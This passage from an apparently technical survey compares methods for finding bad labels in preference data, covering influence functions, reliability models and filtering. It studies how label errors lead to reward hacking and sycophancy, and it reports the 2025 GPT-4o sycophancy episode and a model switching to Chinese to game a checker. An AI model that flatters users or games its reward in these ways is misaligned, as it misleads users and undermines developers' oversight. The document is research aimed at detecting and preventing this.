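All these methods produce a ranked list of examples, which is useful only if fairly few of them cause the problem. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first tested several methods on a problem whose cause they had planted. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained.

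| Method used to choose what to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during training | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The gradient-based method was the weakest of the four here, barely ahead of random removal. This fits poorly with the results of Paulo and colleagues, where EK-FAC did at least as well as a classifier. Part of the difference may be that a judge's task is easy when bad examples are recognizable and the rest are harmless.

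Rosser and Lee then studied seven habits that OLMo 3 acquires in ordinary supervised training, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10 percent of training examples generally reduced these habits no more than random removal did, except for refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model use the phrase less. Training only on coding problems also produced every habit except refusal, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of these habits earlier, as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any chat training brings them out.

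Preference data can have the same problem. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. DPO training raised the rate from 12 to 32 percent, although the researchers found no comparison that rewarded this behavior. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time.

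The sycophancy came from how the developers had built the data. In about half the comparisons, a large model had written every chosen response and a small one every rejected response, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on that half alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, and reversing all its labels gave 0.6 percent. Yet removing the 60,000 of 260,000 comparisons that a probe ranked highest did not reduce the sycophancy. About 75,000 random comparisons from that half were enough to produce the full effect, so most of the data could be removed without changing the result.

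Each of those labels could be correct on its own, since the large model's responses were usually better. A bias that most human annotators share might be spread just as widely, with each comparison slightly increasing the reward model's preference for length. The length bias in the experiments on HH was easier to find because only 6.56 percent of the labels were reversed, and every reversed label was wrong according to the original annotator.

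When the cause is spread across many comparisons like this, an auditor can compare groups of comparisons instead of ranking individual ones. Goodfire removed all the data from four of the 20 models that had written the dataset's responses. This reduced harmful responses by 84 percent, more than removing or reversing the top-ranked comparisons did. In human preference data, the groups could be annotators, sets of instructions or collection periods, if the dataset records them.

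## Which method detects which kind of error?

Reliability models and gradient-based attribution are both sensitive to labels that contradict the reward model. In ordinary training, such a label has a large effect on the parameters, which makes it easier to detect with attribution. A reliability model treats the label as a probable mistake and reduces its effect.

### One formula behind both methods

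Under the ordinary loss, a label with margin m pushes the two scores apart with strength σ(−m). In RE-PO's mixture formula, a label from an annotator with reliability η has this probability:

P = ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)

As m grows, σ(m) rises at the rate σ(m)σ(−m) and σ(−m) falls at the same rate. P therefore rises at (2η − 1)σ(m)σ(−m). The loss is −log P, so dividing by P gives the strength of the push:

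Strength = (2η − 1)σ(m)σ(−m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)]

When η is 1, this formula reduces to σ(−m). When η is 0.9 and the margin is −4, it gives 0.12 instead of 0.98, as shown in the earlier RE-PO table. The push is strongest at m = −½ ln(η/(1 − η)), which is −1.1 when η is 0.9, and weakens on either side. *Reliability-Weighted DPO* uses the same formula but replaces η with a separate weight for each comparison.

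Statisticians call a loss "redescending" if the most extreme observations lose their effect on it. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) uses influence functions to prove that DPO and four of its variants are not redescending. The paper's own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the ordinary push by σ(m)^γ. With the paper's setting of γ = 2, this reduces the push at a margin of −4 to about 0.0003. The reliability formula is also redescending if η is below 1.

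This affects the order in which an auditor should use the methods. A comparison's influence depends partly on the size of its training gradient, and a reliability model's loss shrinks that gradient for glaring errors. At a margin of −4, the gradient is an eighth of its size under the ordinary loss. Influence computed from the reliability model's loss therefore makes glaring errors look nearly harmless, so it is better to find bad labels by computing influence from a model trained with the ordinary loss.

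Besides the margin, a reliability model also uses the annotator's identity, while attribution uses the direction in which the label moves the parameters. Suppose an annotator chooses a response that is 1 point worse in quality and 4 points longer. The earlier reward model, which gives quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, produces a margin of +1, so it scores the chosen response higher even though the label is wrong. With η = 0.9, a reliability model gives the label a 96 percent chance of being correct. Attribution marks the same label as harmful, because its influence on the earlier validation comparison is +0.20 when computed with the better Hessian.

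### What each method can find

Random flips are easiest to find where one response is clearly better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves a limit on detection when each comparison has only one label. If an auditor knows the true margin and considers a flip as likely as not, the best possible guess about whether the label was flipped is still wrong 27 percent of the time at a margin of 1, 12 percent at 2 and 1.8 percent at 4. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires margins of about ln n. For HH, that is 12, a margin at which people would choose the worse response about once in 160,000 times.

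The same paper tested its method on simulated data in which only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels. The method flagged 95 percent of the flips and 0.8 percent of the correct labels. With a real language model and random flips, it flagged only 30 to 31 percent of the flips and 11 to 13 percent of the correct labels. Fujisawa and colleagues report nearly perfect detection of random flips, but they used a version of HH in which GPT-4 had written the preferred responses. Their model could probably detect flips from GPT-4's style.

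Attribution should also find random flips more often than chance, because correct labels tend to lower the validation loss and reversed labels tend to raise it. This works only for flips that affect something the validation set measures. With a validation set of short, good responses, attribution would mostly find flips that favor the longer response.

A reliability model is well suited to finding careless annotators because it combines evidence from all of a person's labels, but it can miss carelessness that comes and goes. Liu, Cai and colleagues model an annotator who switches between careful and random labeling. If someone labels perfectly in half their sessions and guesses in the rest, a single η averages out to 0.75, which is too low for the careful sessions and too high for the others. Estimating η for each session would help if the dataset has timestamps. Neither RE-PO nor attribution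 can distinguish an annotator who always clicks on the left-hand response from one who guesses, because the reward model's input doesn't include each response's position on the screen. The left-right confusion matrix described earlier would reveal this habit.

Attribution is better than reliability models at detecting a bias that annotators share, provided the validation set opposes that bias. Reliability models can treat the bias as accuracy, even when wrong labels are in the minority. *Reliability-Weighted DPO* describes how label flips tied to a particular feature can pull the initial fit in the wrong direction, and reweighting then keeps it there. In its simulations of such flips, which affected 10 to 40 percent of labels, the average error in the direction of the learned preference was 0.591 for ordinary DPO and 0.566 with reweighting, compared with 0.153 with correct labels.

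Both families of methods struggle to detect errors caused by annotators' lack of knowledge. Suppose an annotator is right 95 percent of the time on everyday questions and 40 percent of the time on African politics, which makes up a tenth of the work. Their overall reliability is 0.895, so a reliability model treats their vote for Zuma as 8.5 to 1 evidence in his favor, when the odds should be 3 to 2 against him. RE-PO can correct this only if the model being trained can correctly identify the president. Attribution needs a validation set in which experts have checked similar facts. An auditor might learn from a hundred expert labels that annotators fall for polished falsehoods in general, but that many labels can't cover every fact that annotators get wrong.

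People with minority values may look unreliable even if they never make a mistake. Someone who dislikes caveats might disagree with the majority on a fifth of comparisons. A latent-class model would give this person a reliability of about 0.8, the same as someone who slips at random on a fifth of comparisons. The auditor can tell them apart by looking at which comparisons have suspicious labels, because the first person's will all involve caveats and the second's will be scattered. Asking them the same questions again would also help tell them apart.

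Even this check requires annotator identities. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two people choosing between coffees at different temperatures, one who loves iced coffee and one who loves hot coffee. Their pooled choices are close to 50–50 over large ranges of temperature, although neither person is indifferent. In gradient-based attribution, whether a minority's labels count as helpful or harmful depends on who built the validation set. If the validation comparison has a margin of zero, reversing its label turns every harmful training label into an equally helpful one.

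Close calls are the hardest kind of error to detect. At a margin of zero, RE-PO's probability that a label is correct equals the annotator's η, so the comparison provides no evidence. In gradient-based attribution, the influence of a close call depends on how much the responses differ. "Cyril Ramaphosa." and "It's Cyril Ramaphosa." are so similar that either label barely changes the parameters. Two very different responses of equal merit can produce large gradients, so attribution may flag a label even though neither choice would be wrong.

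Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25 percent of the original HH labels were contaminated. When they read the comparisons their method removed, they found that many involved requests the model should have refused, and that both responses had often provided the information. Reversing the label doesn't correct anything when both responses are bad, and the 25 percent may include many such comparisons, so it isn't a rate of reversed labels.

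The table summarizes these expectations. They follow partly from the mathematics and partly from separate experiments, and the methods may do worse in practice.

| | Latent-class model on overlapping labels | Reliability learned during training (RE-PO) | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip | Found if reliable colleagues labeled the same comparison | Found if the margin is large | Found if it affects what the validation set measures |
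| Careless annotator | Found | Found, given enough labels | Hard to see in single labels |
| Shared bias | Mistaken for accuracy | Missed once the model learns the bias | Found if the validation set opposes it |
| Lack of knowledge | Found if most colleagues know better | Found if the model knows better | Found if experts checked similar facts |
| Minority with different values | Counted as error | Counted as error | Depends on who built the validation set |
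| Close call | Counted as error unless ties are allowed | No evidence either way | Small influence if the responses are alike, possible false alarm if not |
| Annotator identities | Needed | Needed for individual estimates | Not needed |
| Overlapping labels | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Trusted validation set | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Model gradients | Not needed | Needed only for training | Needed for every comparison |

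### Whose answers count as correct?

Reliability models are less objective than the "not needed" entries for a validation set suggest. *Reliability-Weighted DPO* adds a penalty for each label it discounts, so it in effect treats a label as correct if it fits with most of the others. Dawid-Skene similarly relies on agreement among annotators, and RE-PO relies on what the model has learned from their labels and from its earlier training.

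In attribution, whoever writes the validation set decides what is correct, and that may be a very small group. Coyne describes how InstructGPT's developers compared applicants' rankings with their own and graded the responses that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. In an earlier project, researchers gave annotators about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had made. A set of that size could be used for validation, but the audit would then measure how closely annotators share the researchers' judgment, which makes sense under Coyne's extension model.

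Outsiders can read a validation set and object to particular labels, whereas a crowd's shared bias is much harder to inspect. An auditor could also ask two groups with different views to build separate validation sets, then compute influence against both. Labels that are harmful by both standards are better candidates for correction than labels that are harmful by only one.

### Adding up influence by annotator

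Attribution doesn't require annotator identities, but an auditor can use them if they're available. The influence of a group of comparisons on the validation loss is the sum of their individual influences, so the auditor can add up the scores for each annotator's labels, or average them to compare annotators who labeled different numbers of comparisons.

The two-feature reward model shows what this adds. Suppose one response in every comparison is 1 point better, and that it is 2 points longer in half the comparisons and 2 points shorter in the rest. Three kinds of annotators label them. The reward model's weights of 1 and 0.5 are exactly what ordinary training would produce if each group gave the share of labels in this table:

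| Annotator | Share of labels | Correct labels | Estimated reliability | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better response | 38% | 100% | 1.0 | −0.15 |
| Guesses | 24% | 50% | 0.5 | +0.04 |
| Chooses the longer response | 38% | 50% | 1.0 | +0.13 |

When the better response is longer, the reward model gives it a probability of 0.88. The careful annotator and the biased annotator, who chooses by length, both pick it every time, so their estimated reliability is the same. When the better response is shorter, the margin is zero, so the labels provide no evidence of reliability. The reliability estimates therefore identify the guesser but not the biased annotator. Average influence ranks the biased annotator as the most harmful, although the guesser gives just as many correct labels.

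Influence is the weaker method for detecting the guesser. With 67 labels, the standard error of the guesser's average influence is about 0.03, so an average of 0.04 is hard to distinguish from zero. The averages also depend on the validation comparison. If the better response in that comparison were 1 point longer instead of 1 point shorter, the guesser would look worst, at +0.05, and the biased annotator would be almost neutral, at +0.01.

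In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether such sums predict the effect of removing a whole group. In each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training examples and retrained a model without each group. Predicted and actual effects ranked the groups similarly, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often far off. The pattern was similar in a language inference dataset where each group held one crowdworker's examples. A worker's influence was unrelated to the number of examples they contributed. All of these models were forms of logistic regression, which has a convex loss, so the rankings may be less accurate for neural reward models.

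Some evidence is less favorable to influence functions. *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) simulated image annotators with different rates of random error, including a group of five whose rates ranged from 0 to 80 percent. One baseline averaged each annotator's scores from LAVA, a method that values single examples against a reference set. This baseline performed poorly, and the paper suggests that methods built for single examples are unsuited to judging a whole source of data. LAVA doesn't use influence functions, so this is only indirect evidence about them.

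An annotator's total is also relative to everyone else's. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, point out that first-order influence averages zero over the training data, because the training gradients sum to zero at the minimum. In the table above, the three averages, weighted by their shares, add up to zero. Even in a team of excellent annotators, some would probably have positive (harmful) totals, so a company shouldn't dismiss people for having one.

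Richardson and colleagues want to pay data providers according to their influence. They prove that under this scheme, honest reporting is a provider's best strategy if everyone else is honest and providers believe their own errors average out to zero. Annotators who share a bias could sincerely but wrongly believe that their errors average out to zero.

An auditor learns more from an annotator's reliability and average influence together than from either measure alone. High reliability with harmful influence suggests a shared bias, or a validation set with unusual standards. Low reliability with influence near zero suggests guessing. Low reliability with helpful influence may indicate an expert whom the crowd outvotes, the annotator an auditor would most regret removing. Expert reviewers could start by rereading labels from annotators on whom the two measures disagree.

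### A test that would compare them

No published experiment seems to have run both kinds of method on the same preference data. Min and colleagues did not compare their method with an annotator model, and they could not have fitted one to HH because it lacks annotator identities. Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO with label smoothing and other robust losses, but not with attribution. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) benchmarked 13 ways of cleaning preference data, based on language model judges, reward models or simple rules about data quality. None used influence functions or estimated the reliability of individual annotators.

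MultiPref would be a good dataset for a direct comparison, because it has both overlapping labels and annotator identities, with an average of about 180 labels per annotator. Researchers could make several copies and plant one kind of error in each:

- random flips in 10 percent of the labels
- 20 annotators who guess
- a preference for length among half the annotators, which decides only comparisons of similar quality
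- wrong answers on one specialized topic, from everyone except a few experts

They would run Dawid-Skene, RE-PO and influence functions on every copy, along with a score that combines reliability and influence. Simple baselines should include gradient size and flagging every choice of the longer response. Each method should get the same 100 expert labels, because otherwise a win for attribution might show only that expert labels are useful. Influence functions would use these labels as the validation set, and the reliability models would use them as gold questions.

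Tests with planted errors can't show how well the methods detect real ones, so experts should also judge the comparisons whose labels each method ranks as most suspicious in the original data. The experts should not see the original labels or know which method chose each comparison, and they should be able to answer that both choices are defensible. The control group should consist of random comparisons with similar differences in response length. One hundred labels per method would be too few, because the difference between precisions of 47 and 37 percent would have a standard error of 7 points. With 400 per method, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

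The copy with length bias would be the most informative. If RE-PO with 100 gold questions found the biased labels as well as influence functions did, companies that record annotator identities would have little reason to compute gradients for every comparison. If influence functions found many more, the gold questions would not have been enough to stop RE-PO from learning the bias. A second group of experts with different views should build another validation set, so the researchers can measure how much each result depends on whose judgment they trusted.

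## Which label errors lead to reward hacking?

Wrong labels differ greatly in how much harm they do after optimization, and the direction of the errors matters more than their number. As an earlier example showed, random flips shrink a preference without reversing it. Flips at rate ρ turn a preference p into p′, where

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ρ)(p − 0.5)

For example, flipping labels at a rate of 0.2 turns a 90 percent preference into a 74 percent one. As long as the flip rate ρ is below one half, every preference stays on the same side of 50 percent.

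Errors that all favor one kind of response can push a preference across that line. Suppose users state a false belief, and annotators choose between a response that agrees and one that corrects them. Without errors, the agreeing response wins 40 percent of the time. The table compares random flips with errors that turn a quarter of the agreeing response's losses into wins.

| | Labels reversed | Agreeing response wins | Its margin | Agreeing responses after optimization |
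|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| Random flips | 25% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| One-sided errors | 15% | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |

The last column assumes that the language model initially agrees half the time and that training finds the optimal solution under a KL penalty with τ = 0.1. With random flips, optimization still makes the language model more accurate, though less so than with clean labels. The one-sided errors reverse fewer labels, but they cause agreement to earn the most reward.

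Collecting more labels doesn't average out a bias like this, even if annotators' states are independent of each other, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note.

### How random flips shrink the margins

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment described earlier, also trained two reward models on about 160,000 HH comparisons after reversing 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the labels at random. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Wu trained each several times and tested it on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

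DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30 percent were reversed. The average margin shrank much faster. According to a curve fitted to the results, it halved when 16.3 percent of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6 percent for Gemma.

Most of this follows from arithmetic, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. If a reward model fitted the flipped labels perfectly, a margin of 4 would halve when about 10 percent of labels were flipped, a margin of 2 at 20 percent, and a very small margin at 25 percent. DeBERTa's result is within this range. Gemma's is above it, so Gemma can't have fitted the flipped labels perfectly.

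*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trained reward models on graded preferences, also found that accuracy declines slowly as more of the labels are replaced with random ones. The average score on RewardBench was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three quarters. With all of them replaced, it fell to 0.532, close to chance.

Smaller margins matter little for Best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. They matter more in reinforcement learning, where halving every margin has the same effect as doubling τ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model writes, even if the reward model is highly accurate. A developer could offset a uniform reduction in margins by lowering τ.

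Random flips have a side effect that is harder to offset. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10 percent reversed and 0.29 with 30 percent. At 50 percent, Wu reports a rank correlation of 0.39, but the ordinary correlation was 0.15. Labels reversed half the time contain no information about length, so the reward model's preference for length there must come from something other than the annotators. Random flips may therefore lead to some reward hacking indirectly, by weakening the evidence about quality until a reward model relies more on surface features.

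An auditor who looked only at accuracy would probably miss 10 percent label corruption. A standard statistical test that compared the reward model with one trained on clean labels detected 10 percent corruption 64 percent of the time and 20 percent corruption every time. However, the comparison requires clean labels, and an auditor who already had them would have less need for the test.

### Rising scores without better responses

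Wu then used the corrupted reward models for Best-of-N. A Gemma model generated 64 responses to each of 200 HH prompts, and each reward model selected its highest-scoring response from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 responses. Wu judged the selected responses with a reward model trained on the original labels.

Selecting responses with a reward model trained on clean labels raised the judge's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as label corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50 percent. Yet the scores from every reward model trained on corrupted labels kept rising with N, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

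A rising reward during Best-of-N is not evidence that the responses are getting better, because the reward would rise even if the scores were random numbers. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

A reward model can't learn quality from labels that are right only half the time, so the zero gain at 50 percent is expected. The gradual decline at lower error rates is more informative. Even at 50 percent, selection did about as well as picking a response at random. One-sided errors are more dangerous because stronger selection can make the responses worse than random ones.

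The experiment also couldn't detect harm from biases in HH itself. The judge was trained on the original HH labels and was itself biased toward length, so it would tend to rate longer responses higher whether or not they were better.

### Are errors on close calls more harmful?

In another experiment, Wu reversed the labels on either the 30 percent of comparisons with the lowest margins or the 30 percent with the highest. Both reward models nearly lost the ability to tell good responses from bad after the low-margin reversals, but largely kept it after the high-margin ones. DeBERTa ranked 40 percent of test comparisons differently from the clean model after the low-margin reversals and 23 percent after the high-margin ones. Reversing a random 30 percent of labels changed 20 percent of its rankings, and reversing a random half changed 44 percent.

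If this is right, auditors should worry most about label errors on close comparisons. But the result is surprising, and the paper doesn't define the margin used to sort the comparisons.

The most natural definition is the size of the score difference under a clean reward model, regardless of which response the annotator chose. Suppose labels match that model's ranking 52 percent of the time on the lowest 30 percent of comparisons, 68 percent on the middle 40 percent and 90 percent on the highest 30 percent. Reversing the labels on the lowest group lowers the overall match only from 70 to 69 percent, because those labels still match 48 percent of the time. Reversing the highest group lowers it to 46 percent, so the labels would slightly favor the worse responses. The larger effect from the highest group is the opposite of what Wu found.

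The margin could also be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, as elsewhere in this subject. The lowest margins would then be negative and belong to labels that conflict with the reward model's ranking. DeBERTa ranked about two thirds of the test comparisons correctly. If it did about as well on the training data, nearly all of the lowest 30 percent would be such labels. Reversing them would make the labels agree with the clean model, which should strengthen its ranking rather than destroy it.

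Wu suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close calls. This is plausible for correct labels, because those with small margins affect training more. But a reversed label in a clear case has an even larger effect, as explained earlier, so Wu's suggestion doesn't explain why those reversals did so little. Until someone repeats the experiment with a stated definition, its result is weak evidence that close calls matter more.

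### What earlier noise experiments found

The 2024 study by Gao and colleagues is an older test of the same question. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, using DPO on summaries and on helpful dialogue. A reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the correct preferences, and they corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of them in three ways:

- Random noise reversed every label with the same probability.
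- Stochastic noise chose each response with a probability that depended on the score difference, so most errors fell on close calls.
- Gaussian noise added a random error to each score before comparing them, which also affected mainly close calls.

The win rate was how often the large reward model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO. Below 30 percent noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45 percent noise but did harm at 50 percent.

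At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise did similar damage, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. This fits poorly with Wu's result, because two of the three types concentrated errors on pairs of nearly equal responses and did no more harm than random flips. But the designs differ, since a noisy choice between such responses is wrong at most about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every low-margin label.

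Their filtering test also suggests that many close calls can be dropped. They removed comparisons on which the large reward model was less than 80 percent confident, which discarded more than half the data but improved the results under stochastic and Gaussian noise. Filtering didn't help against random noise, which was just as common among the remaining comparisons. A real auditor couldn't apply this filter exactly, because it used the same scores that defined the correct answers.

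Evidence from a control task gives even less support to the idea that errors on close calls are especially harmful. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained software to land a simulated spacecraft using only comparisons, about 25 percent of them wrong. Errors confined to near-ties reduced the final score only from 262 to 258, but independent flips reduced it to 70 for a method without a critic, a component that predicts future reward. Adding a critic removed the damage. Landing a spacecraft is very different from judging chatbot responses, but the result agrees with the arithmetic that reversing a near-tie loses little because the two options are almost equally good.

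*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which also makes more errors on close calls. Of these labels, 33.6 percent differed from the noiseless ones. The predicted relationship between optimization and reward still held, though less tightly. The researchers suspect more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

None of these experiments tested errors that consistently favor the same trait, such as agreement or lists. Their findings that the type of noise hardly matters and that near-ties are harmless therefore apply only to errors that tend to cancel out.

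### When close calls all go the same way

A few hundred comparisons between similarly good responses can strongly bias a reward model if annotators always decide them the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with at most 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback and removed those that contained lists or bold text. They then added a small number of comparisons in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one won.

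The effect was measured by having each reward model score 200 pairs of responses that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher half the time.

| Share of added comparisons | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.14 percent in the table is at most about 100 comparisons. Flipping 0.14 percent of the labels at random would have no measurable effect.

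The experiment made bias unusually easy to learn. It removed all other formatted responses, so nothing counteracted the added comparisons, and each pair differed only in the feature being tested. In ordinary data, good and bad responses both contain lists, so the same number of biased labels would probably have less influence. Still, the result shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference from a group of labels far too small to affect its overall accuracy.

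Zhang and colleagues then optimized language models against the biased reward models. In the basic version, a Llama model wrote five responses to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The share of responses with bold text and lists increased, even with the reward model trained without added comparisons, which still mildly preferred bold text.

Methods that generate new responses during training amplified the bias more than ordinary DPO did. One round of DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further rounds with fresh responses increased it. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced more bias. According to the researchers, this happens because adding a list is easier than improving an answer.

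A systematic error leads to reward hacking only if the language model can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic answer checkers, concludes that systematic errors a model can't exploit behave much like noise. In one case, faulty tests for programming problems raised the reward during training, but accuracy on new problems didn't change and the share of wrongly accepted answers didn't grow over 800 steps. By contrast, when a checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

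These checkers are programs, but the distinction also applies to human labels. Suppose annotators wrongly prefer responses that name Zuma as South Africa's president. The language model can exploit that error only on the few prompts about South African politics. If annotators prefer longer or more agreeable responses, the model can exploit the error on almost any prompt.

### When does optimization increase sycophancy?

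Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which optimization makes a behavior more common. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let r be the response's reward, and let w = exp(r/τ). As noted earlier, ideal optimization under a KL penalty weights each response by w, so the new rate of agreement is the average of g × w divided by the average of w. Subtracting the original rate gives

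Change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average E are over responses from the original model. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses tend to have higher values of w.

If a share p of the original responses agree, the formula becomes

Change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[w]

where m₁ is the average w of agreeing responses and m₀ is the average w of the others. Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one, and τ is 0.1. If the original model agrees 30 percent of the time, the optimized one agrees 76 percent of the time. If the original agrees only 1 percent of the time, the rate rises to 7 percent. A language model that already resists false beliefs is therefore partly protected, but not immune.

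For Best-of-N, the corresponding result is

Change in the rate of agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the original model's responses that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, the formula depends increasingly on the very highest-scoring responses.

Weak optimization increases agreement if agreeing responses have the higher average reward, but under strong optimization a few extreme scores can reverse the result. For example, suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99 percent of correcting responses score 0 and the remaining 1 percent score 3. At τ = 1, m₁ is 2.7 and m₀ is 1.2, so agreement increases. At τ = 1/3, m₁ is 20 and m₀ is 82, so agreement decreases. A developer can't assume that a harmless result at one strength of optimization will hold at another.

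### Which comparisons create the bias

Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, can make the average reward of agreeing responses higher than that of correcting ones. A comparison between two agreeing responses can teach the reward model which of them is better written, but not whether agreement is better than correction.

They summarize the mixed pairs with a bias statistic:

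B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response in a given mixed pair. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has enough data and capacity, B equals the difference in average reward between the two groups. A positive B then means weak optimization will increase agreement.

B can be negative even when annotators usually prefer the agreeing response. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing responses win with probability 0.6, for a log-odds of 0.41, and the other 10 percent are so bad that they win with probability 0.01, for a log-odds of −4.60. Agreeing responses win 54 percent of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because the few very bad responses pull the average below zero. Conversely, a reward model can favor agreement on average even though annotators usually reject it.

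This example is also an exception to the rule that random flips are fairly harmless. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, the probability of 0.6 becomes 0.56 and the probability of 0.01 becomes 0.206, so B changes from −0.09 to +0.08. The flips don't change which response wins in any pair, but they shrink large margins much more than small ones. Random errors can therefore create a bias toward agreement if the main evidence against agreement comes from a few terrible responses.

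The equality between B and the difference in average reward depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses with inconsistent preferences, for which B is +0.32 but agreeing responses get an average reward 0.07 lower. They also prove that if B is positive and large compared with the reward model's error on mixed pairs, agreeing responses get the higher average reward.

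The explanation of why annotators might favor agreement is partly conjecture. Annotators may find agreement kinder even when they know the user is wrong. They may also share the user's mistake, which seems most likely when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, as in PRISM and Arena. If so, having someone else label the responses should reduce sycophancy. A developer could test this by collecting a second set of labels for the same comparisons from people who didn't write the prompts.

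### How often reward models favor agreement

The researchers looked for this bias in three public reward models trained on human preferences, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They added social pressure to factual questions by having the user either suggest a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenge the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that were accurate.

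On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the reward models gave agreeing responses a higher average reward than correcting ones. The share was similar for all three models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

Some of the positive cases may be small differences due to chance. With 64 responses in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.18 standard deviations of the scores. The researchers acknowledge that style is another possible explanation. The instructions to support the user may have made responses warmer or more confident, and the study didn't control for length or emotional tone. The prompts also included "What is your favorite color?", and agreeing that the answer is blue isn't really a factual error.

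To test whether the difference predicts behavior, the researchers divided the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses had the higher average reward. They then ran Best-of-N with a different language model, which received no special instructions. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing responses scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the same language model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original.

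The same reward model measured the difference and selected the responses, so the measurements and selections were bound to agree to some extent. The test is still useful because the responses came from another language model that nobody had told to agree or correct. It confirms the link from reward to behavior, but not the link from labels to reward, because the researchers didn't change or examine the labels behind the three reward models. The formatting experiment provides causal evidence of that second link for lists and bold text, and Min and colleagues' reversed labels provide some for sycophancy.

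At least one result doesn't fit the theory. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic even though the labels on mixed pairs mostly opposed agreement. The theory assumes that the reward model can fit every prompt separately, but a real model also generalizes from comparisons unrelated to false premises.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI gives its explanation for the change in behavior in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

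The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses. This was an early assessment of several combined changes, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

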